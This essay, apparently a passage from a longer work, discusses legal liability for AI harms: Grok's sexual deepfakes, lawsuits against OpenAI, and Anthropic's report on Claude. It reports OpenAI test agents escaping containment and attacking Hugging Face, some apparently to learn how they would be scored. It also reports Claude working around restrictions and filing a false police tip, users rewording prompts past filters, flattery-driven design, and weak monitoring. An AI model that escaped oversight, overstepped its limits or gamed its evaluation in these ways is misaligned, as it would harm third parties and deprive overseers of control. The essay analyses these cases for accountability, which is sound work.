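The pen is a poor comparison to Grok for two reasons. First, drawing a convincing nude of a neighbor takes skill, whereas a Grok user only has to supply a photograph and a sentence, and xAI's model generates the image. Second, a pen maker loses control of the pen once it is sold, while xAI operates the computers that process every request to Grok.

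On 14 January, Musk posted that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok: "Literally zero." He said that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts produced something unexpected, the company would fix the bug immediately. His own account doesn't fit the comparison of Grok to a pen, because pens don't refuse requests. If Grok does, somebody at xAI decided what it should refuse and how difficult it should be for a user to get around those refusals.

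### What the design changes show

xAI changed the design quickly once governments objected. On 9 January it limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical limits. Landers, Cuevas and Craig, in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, describe one of them, which stopped Grok from putting real people in swimsuits or underwear in places where the law forbids such pictures.

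The changes worked only partly. At first the separate Grok app kept producing explicit images, and the Associated Press found that a free account in California could still make pictures of other people without their consent. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still hosted explicit content. Reuters found that Grok made sexualized images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

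Someone could read these failures as proof that the company lacked control. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Landers that effective safeguards are really difficult to build because users find creative ways around them. She also noted that American law makes no exception for testers who generate illegal images of children, so honest developers risk prosecution if they test for such images in the usual way, by attacking the model as a malicious user would.

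This is a good excuse for some leaks, particularly those that took a user many attempts, but not for launching the feature. A company that can't reliably filter an image editor can still decide not to offer it, or to offer it only for landscapes and pets, and xAI had complete control over that decision. The geographical limit also shows that the remaining leaks were partly xAI's choice, because software that can refuse a request from a country where the picture is illegal can refuse the same request from anywhere else.

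The company also seems to have prepared little. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. European law required X to publish annual assessments of its service's risks, and she found that none of the three mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item."

### Regulators and the limits of their powers

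Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January. India gave X 72 hours to report what it had done, French officials referred the matter to prosecutors, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. Attorneys general from 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia also wrote to the company about its obligation to prevent such abuse.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Three weeks later, Ofcom (2026) explained why it couldn't also investigate the separate Grok app for creating illegal images. The Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. It generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person in private. If the picture is pornographic, the Act does apply, but the main duty is to keep children from seeing it. So Ofcom could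 more easily use the Act against X, xAI's sister company, for spreading a picture than against xAI for making it.

By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content. The European Commission's investigation, which began on 26 January, was still open in early December, when the European Union's new ban on such tools took effect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites remained accessible.

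American legislators have mostly targeted users. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them, but it gives victims no damages. In January the Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue people who knowingly make or share the fakes. Minnesota went further by passing a law against "nudify" apps, and xAI sued to block it. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticizes the law for not being narrowly targeted, but welcomes the judge's question about why xAI waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent.

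### Suing the maker, and suing the user

On 15 January the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York. She alleges that Grok made sexual images of her, including one that showed her as a child, and kept making them after she objected. She says Grok confirmed that she didn't consent and promised to stop. She also says the company retaliated by cutting off her income from X. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue there.

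If her account is true, the company can't use the usual excuse that it couldn't foresee the harm. It would have known about a particular victim and a particular kind of picture, which is far more than a manufacturer knows when it sells a knife or a gun. A promise from a chatbot isn't the same as a decision by a manager, but the company chose to let Grok answer complaints that way.

She argues in her suit that Grok is a defective product. Baldocchi explains that under New York law she has to show that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury, and a jury would weigh the product's usefulness against its dangers. The question is what xAI should have built, so she doesn't have to prove that xAI wanted users to break the law. xAI can still argue that the users' choices were the real cause of her injury. But that argument is weak if the defect is a lack of protection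 against exactly those choices, just as it was weak for the decorator who left the door unlocked.

A group of women began a similar class action in California. The judge let them keep their names secret, and later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. These decisions concern how and where the case proceeds, not whether Grok was defective.

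In July xAI sued a Grok user, a 67-year-old South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting a minor. xAI alleges that he opened accounts under false names and kept rewording his prompts until they got past Grok's filters. It stresses that Grok repeatedly refused his requests, and says that so far in 2026 it has suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

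If the allegations are true, he deserves most of the blame for those pictures, and xAI is entitled to say so. But its account cuts both ways. A user who keeps asking for abuse images after repeated refusals is sending the company a very clear warning, and the more persistent he was, the more chances xAI had to close his accounts. (The false names may have made the pattern harder to see.)

Deepfake Watch contrasts xAI's reporting figures with a complaint filed against the company a week earlier. In it, a woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abuse images from one photograph of her at age eleven. She says xAI sent the clearinghouse a single report with only the original, innocent photograph attached, and did not answer investigators who asked for more. Neither side has proved its account in court, and xAI could have filed many reports and still failed badly in this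 one case.

### When the tool gives advice

A chatbot can also contribute to harm by what it says. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A widow has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack. A survivor filed another suit in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the widow's case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarizes the company's argument that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and owed nobody a warning. The widow has replied that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct.

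The claim that OpenAI could not have known is ambiguous. It might mean that no employee read the conversations, which is likely with hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI's computers processed every message, and a system that can answer a question about a gun can often detect when a user's questions together suggest danger. So the court needs to know what the user typed, in what order, and whether a reasonable system would have flagged the messages. If he revealed nothing beyond asking how a shotgun works, the company's defense is strong, because a hunter may ask the same question.

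A duty to warn is harder to establish. American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from other people's crimes, but it makes exceptions for some relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Whether a chatbot company resembles a therapist depends on how its product is used. It does when a lonely man confides in the chatbot every night, but when he asks for opening hours, the company is more like a telephone company. A duty to report every alarming chat would also get novelists and many other harmless people reported to the police.

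State governments have instead gone to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September its attorney general asked for an emergency order to stop the company developing new models (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits.

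According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they weren't. The examples include helping with violence and suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and of designing some models to flatter users so they would keep coming back. These are allegations, and OpenAI may be able to refute many of them.

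The charge of deception largely avoids the problem of intervening choice. If OpenAI misled parents, it did so before any child typed a word. And in many of the examples the user is the victim. Hart and Honoré's rule requires a free and informed act, which is a poor description of a suicidal teenager who trusts a machine because the company said it was suitable for his age. (The complaints also cite OpenAI agents that committed computer crimes nobody had asked for, where there is no user's choice to blame, a problem that California's later suit over the attack on Hugging Face also raises.)

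### Whether a chatbot is a product

A chatbot maker's liability depends largely on whether courts treat the chatbot as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let a mother proceed with a suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots her fourteen-year-old son had used heavily before he killed himself. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She was deciding only whether the case could continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

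Her distinction is easy to apply to some features, such as a missing age check, but harder to apply to the Florida State University case. Failing to end a conversation about planning a shooting is a design fault, but the widow also complains about what ChatGPT said, which OpenAI can call expression.

Companies have another possible defense in Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet services from liability for information provided by others. It usually protects a platform when a user uploads a fake nude made elsewhere. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that AI summaries are different, because the company's system writes new text instead of passing on other people's. In June a German court held Google liable for false summaries and rejected its defense that users could check them. By the same reasoning, when xAI's system turns a user's photograph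 of a clothed woman into a fake nude, xAI provides most of what is objectionable in the image.

### Evidence from before and after the safeguards

xAI could resolve much of the argument about control by publishing its own records. The useful figure would be the number of sexualized edits of real people per thousand requests, measured in the same way before 29 December, during the following fortnight, and after each change. If the rate fell by 95 per cent on 14 January, the company could have prevented most of the harm with two weeks' work. If it barely moved, Pfefferkorn's point about creative users would carry more weight, and the case for withdrawing the feature altogether would be stronger.

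Grok began refusing such requests only in some countries, so researchers could also check whether misuse fell there and stayed level elsewhere. This would separate the safeguard's effect from that of the bad publicity, although some users would disguise their location.

The records would also need to cover other tools, because users may have switched to them. The Center's estimate works out to about 273,000 sexualized images a day. Suppose that safeguards cut this to 70,000, and that people used other apps to make 50,000 more a day as a result. The safeguards would then have prevented about 153,000 images a day instead of 203,000, which is still a very large number.

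Makers would learn more from a verdict on whether Grok's design was defective than from another ruling on accomplices, especially if the jury had to decide how much the users' choices reduced xAI's share of the responsibility. A decision on OpenAI's motion could clarify whether a company must notice danger in conversations that only its software has processed. Ofcom may publish something useful sooner, because it can legally require X to provide information about what it knew and when.

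## Who answers when an AI system acts without a user's instruction?

The firm in the fake-photograph case can point to a boy who chose to make the picture. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing left the closed computer environment that was supposed to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The argument that users answer for how they use tools doesn't apply to this attack, because no user decided on it.

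The comparison with tools fits agents poorly even when they have users. Someone who swings a hammer chooses both which nail to hit and how to hit it, but someone who gives an agent a task usually leaves the method to the agent. If a woman asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon and it breaks into an airline's booking system to get one, she didn't choose the break-in, and if she got the agent from a reputable company, she had little reason to expect it.

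OpenAI's agents had tasks too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI would score the test. (A machine of the kind Russell wants, unsure what people would allow, would have had a reason to ask first.)

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the underlying problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because one of them could predict and control it. But a learning machine changes its own rules of behavior as it operates, so it may do something neither could have predicted or prevented. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for that. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept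 that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover everything these machines do.

One reply is that such gaps are rare, because people can often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the details, as the workmen in Edinburgh could with their paraffin lamps. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), adds that when a machine does something unexpected, people can still hold one another responsible in several ways, such as demanding an explanation.

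Rare gaps in responsibility could still matter. Suppose a lab's AI agents have a 1 in 10 chance of escaping, and the lab cuts this to 1 in 1,000 by taking every precaution that any expert recommends. If the agents escape anyway, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The same is true when a careful driver hits a child who runs into the road, so such gaps aren't unique to AI. They may be harder to recognize with AI, though, because experts know much less about which precautions are enough.

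Another reply, from Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), is that a person of sufficiently high rank could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This resembles guaranteeing a friend's loan, where the guarantor has done nothing wrong but has to pay if the friend defaults.

This is a good way to ensure that somebody pays compensation and explains what happened, but it can't make an innocent person guilty. Requiring high rank is important because otherwise a company could have a junior engineer sign the form. An executive who must answer for a test also has a strong reason to ask about precautions before it starts.

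### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted roughly two and a half days. About 1,200 agents allegedly took part in a message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). That is nearly 300 actions an hour, too many for a person to check one by one, so OpenAI's control depended on how it set up the test and how well its monitoring worked.

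The state says the monitoring failed. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office losing control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. OpenAI's public log lists only 28 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). Some of the unlisted incidents may have been trivial, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI hid serious attacks. But outsiders can't tell, and the state says the company refused to give details of all of them.

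The suit makes two legal claims. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring that it did not provide. Like the deception claims in the other states' suits over ChatGPT, this claim concerns the company's own statements, so it doesn't depend on who is responsible for an agent's actions.

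The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous. A court might accept a similar argument about computer networks, but the state would have to show a danger to the general public as well as the harm to Hugging Face.

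Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change the practices he objects to and give up the profits from them. He also wants each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted all 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, they would total $88 million. The order to change its practices may therefore matter more than the penalties.

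### Whether the attack was foreseeable

The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks by themselves and often took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task. The state says OpenAI still removed or left out its public models' safeguards during testing, and used a test environment with known kinds of weakness. The complaint adds that, in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped.

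The complaint also describes the models as unpredictable. This is consistent with calling the attack foreseeable, because OpenAI only needed to foresee that agents with hacking skills might get out and use those skills on somebody. That risk is specific enough to suggest precautions such as better monitoring.

The words "ignored or missed" leave open whether OpenAI's staff were reckless or only negligent.

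Some independent evidence supports the charge of poor monitoring. Two researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, later tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

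OpenAI itself announced the attack on July 21 and has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In a statement to the press, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to "single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer is not due before mid-December.

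Pusateri's reply gives OpenAI limited help. If every lab had identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly say the attack came as a surprise. The reply is more useful on the question of care, since courts often compare a company with others in its field, but matching the field may not be enough. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court still held the owners liable because, as Judge Learned Hand wrote, a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

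### One company in every role

In the fake-photograph case, a university team, a lab, a firm and a user could all blame one another. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI had built the agents, was running them on its own systems and had given them their tasks. According to City & State PA (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI was therefore the developer, the deployer and the user, with no downstream company or user to share the blame. It bears the most responsibility whether one divides responsibility by knowledge, control, profit or the ability to prevent harm.

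Bonta drew the same conclusion at his press conference, where he rejected the idea that people can "pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He is right that the agents' independence doesn't excuse the people who ran the test. If the state's account is true, there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes, because people at OpenAI could have prevented the attack and had good reason to try.

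The problem of many hands remains inside the company. One employee may have removed a safeguard because the test required it, another may have assumed the environment was secure, and a third may have had too little time to finish the monitoring system. The company should answer to Hugging Face and the public for all of them, but that doesn't determine how much each employee is to blame.

### Claude's false tip to the police

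Anthropic has had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

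In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The report supports Pusateri's claim that other labs have the same problem, and it deserves some credit because Anthropic published it. But the harm was small partly by luck. If the tip had named a real man and detectives had searched his house, he would have had a serious complaint against Anthropic, even if everyone there had been careful. Whether he could win compensation would depend on which legal rule applied.

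### Four legal models

Suppose that a developer's test agents break into a school's network and the school spends $40,000 restoring its records. Under any of the four models below, the school must prove its loss and show that those agents caused it. It must also prove the following:

| Model | What else the school must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and harm of this kind was foreseeable. | The evidence about care is inside the company. |
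| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Running such tests is abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the loss. | A court has to treat a software test like blasting with dynamite. |
| An employer's liability for employees | A human employee who did the same would have committed a legal wrong in the course of the job. | An AI agent isn't an employee, or even a legal person. |
| A keeper's liability for animals | For a wild animal, its dangerous nature caused the loss. For a domestic one, the keeper also knew or had reason to know that it was dangerous. | A court has to decide which kind of animal an agent resembles, and who keeps it. |

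Negligence is the ordinary rule and the easiest to apply to AI, because it concerns what people did. But a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, so the school would bear the cost of an accident it couldn't have prevented. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from agents. American courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and much of the harm from a computer break-in is financial.

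Strict liability answers Hawthorne's question directly. Courts apply it to activities such as blasting, which remain very dangerous however carefully people do them and which few people do. Testing agents that can hack seems to fit that description fairly well, whereas an agent that sorts a dentist's appointments doesn't. (The other familiar kind of strict liability, for defective products, is a poor fit here because OpenAI was using the experimental agents itself and had not sold them to anyone.)

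An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer chose and supervised him carefully. It usually escapes liability only if he was doing something unconnected with the job. American courts have sometimes interpreted that connection broadly. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returned to his ship at night and turned wheels on the dry dock where it was under repair, which flooded the dock and made the ship fall over. The court made the government pay, even though he wasn't helping the Coast Guard, because harm by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship there.

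By that reasoning, a developer should answer when agents with hacking skills hack somebody during a test, even though nobody wanted them to. The comparison is imperfect because an employee can understand a rule, fear losing his job and pay for the damage himself. An agent doesn't pay anything, so people have to bear the whole burden of preventing harm.

The comparison with animals is in some ways more accurate. Nobody can predict when a bad-tempered dog will bite, or whom, but its keeper knows that it might. After 80 losses of control, a developer couldn't claim it had no warning. For the first incident, liability would depend largely on whether a court thought the agent was more like a dog or a tiger, since a tiger's keeper is liable even if the tiger has never hurt anyone.

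This rule makes the keeper pay, even if someone else was the breeder. A developer that tests its own agents is both, but if a small business downloads an open-weight agent and runs it on its own computers, the business would presumably be the keeper. The developer might then owe nothing unless it had been careless, even though it knows far more about how the agent tends to behave.

### AB 316 and the proposals in Congress

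Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the simplest legal version of the responsibility gap, but the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault.

So the law removes an excuse but doesn't create a new ground for liability, and the school would still have to prove negligence or some other ground. A developer could also argue that no reasonable company would have expected its agents to behave as they did, an argument very close to Matthias's. AB 316 covers harm to the plaintiff, so it fits a suit by Hugging Face more obviously than one by the state.

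There is no comparable federal law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in September 2026 several senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI when people misuse it. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. That is plausible for civil liability. Criminal liability is a worse fit, because serious crimes usually require intent or recklessness, and in the hardest cases nobody intended the attack or knew of an unreasonable risk. Holding users liable could also be unfair to people like the woman who only wanted a cheap flight.

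The SAFE AI Act addresses the problem more directly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside AI companies. If the final text imposes that liability without requiring proof of carelessness, it would effectively be strict liability. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so even quick passage would not help anyone an agent harms next year.

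### Would strict liability deter useful work?

The usual objection to strict liability is that it punishes careful developers and so discourages valuable research. Developers test an agent's hacking skills partly to learn how dangerous the agent is, and the public may be worse off if fear of liability stops such tests.

Suppose a test is worth $3 million to a developer and, even with reasonable care, has a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 million of harm, so the expected harm is $4 million. Under negligence, the careful developer pays for none of the harm and runs the test, although its expected harm exceeds its value. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $4 million and cancels the test. It would still run a test with the same risk that was worth $6 million. In this simple case, strict liability deters only the tests that aren't worth their risk.

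But suppose the test would also teach other companies how to protect their networks, which is worth $5 million to them. Its total benefit is then $8 million, twice the expected harm, yet the developer would still cancel it because it receives only $3 million of that benefit. The objection is correct about research of this kind. A reasonable reply is that the public should pay for benefits it wants, perhaps through a $2 million grant toward the test, rather than leave the cost to whichever school the agents happen to attack.

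Critics also say that strict liability favors large firms, which can afford insurance and lawyers. That is partly true, but strict liability can also be too lenient on small firms. A company worth $5 million can lose at most $5 million, even if its AI agents do $200 million of damage, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to be careful.

Compulsory insurance would help with this, as it does for drivers, because an insurer can charge careless developers more. But it would cost small firms proportionately more, and insurers have very little experience of AI accidents to base prices on. Legislators could limit both problems by applying strict liability only to the most capable models and the most dangerous tests, which few small firms run. A start-up that builds a scheduling assistant could stay under ordinary negligence law.

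Even strict liability doesn't help a victim who doesn't know whose agents broke in. The state says that the victims of OpenAI's agents include schools, small businesses and government bodies, but Focal News notes that the complaint doesn't name the public agencies, which leaves many unable to tell whether they were among them. In August, State Attorneys General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) asked the company to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, which would help lawyers who already know about the attack. Requiring developers to tell every victim promptly might help a small school more than replacing negligence with strict liability.
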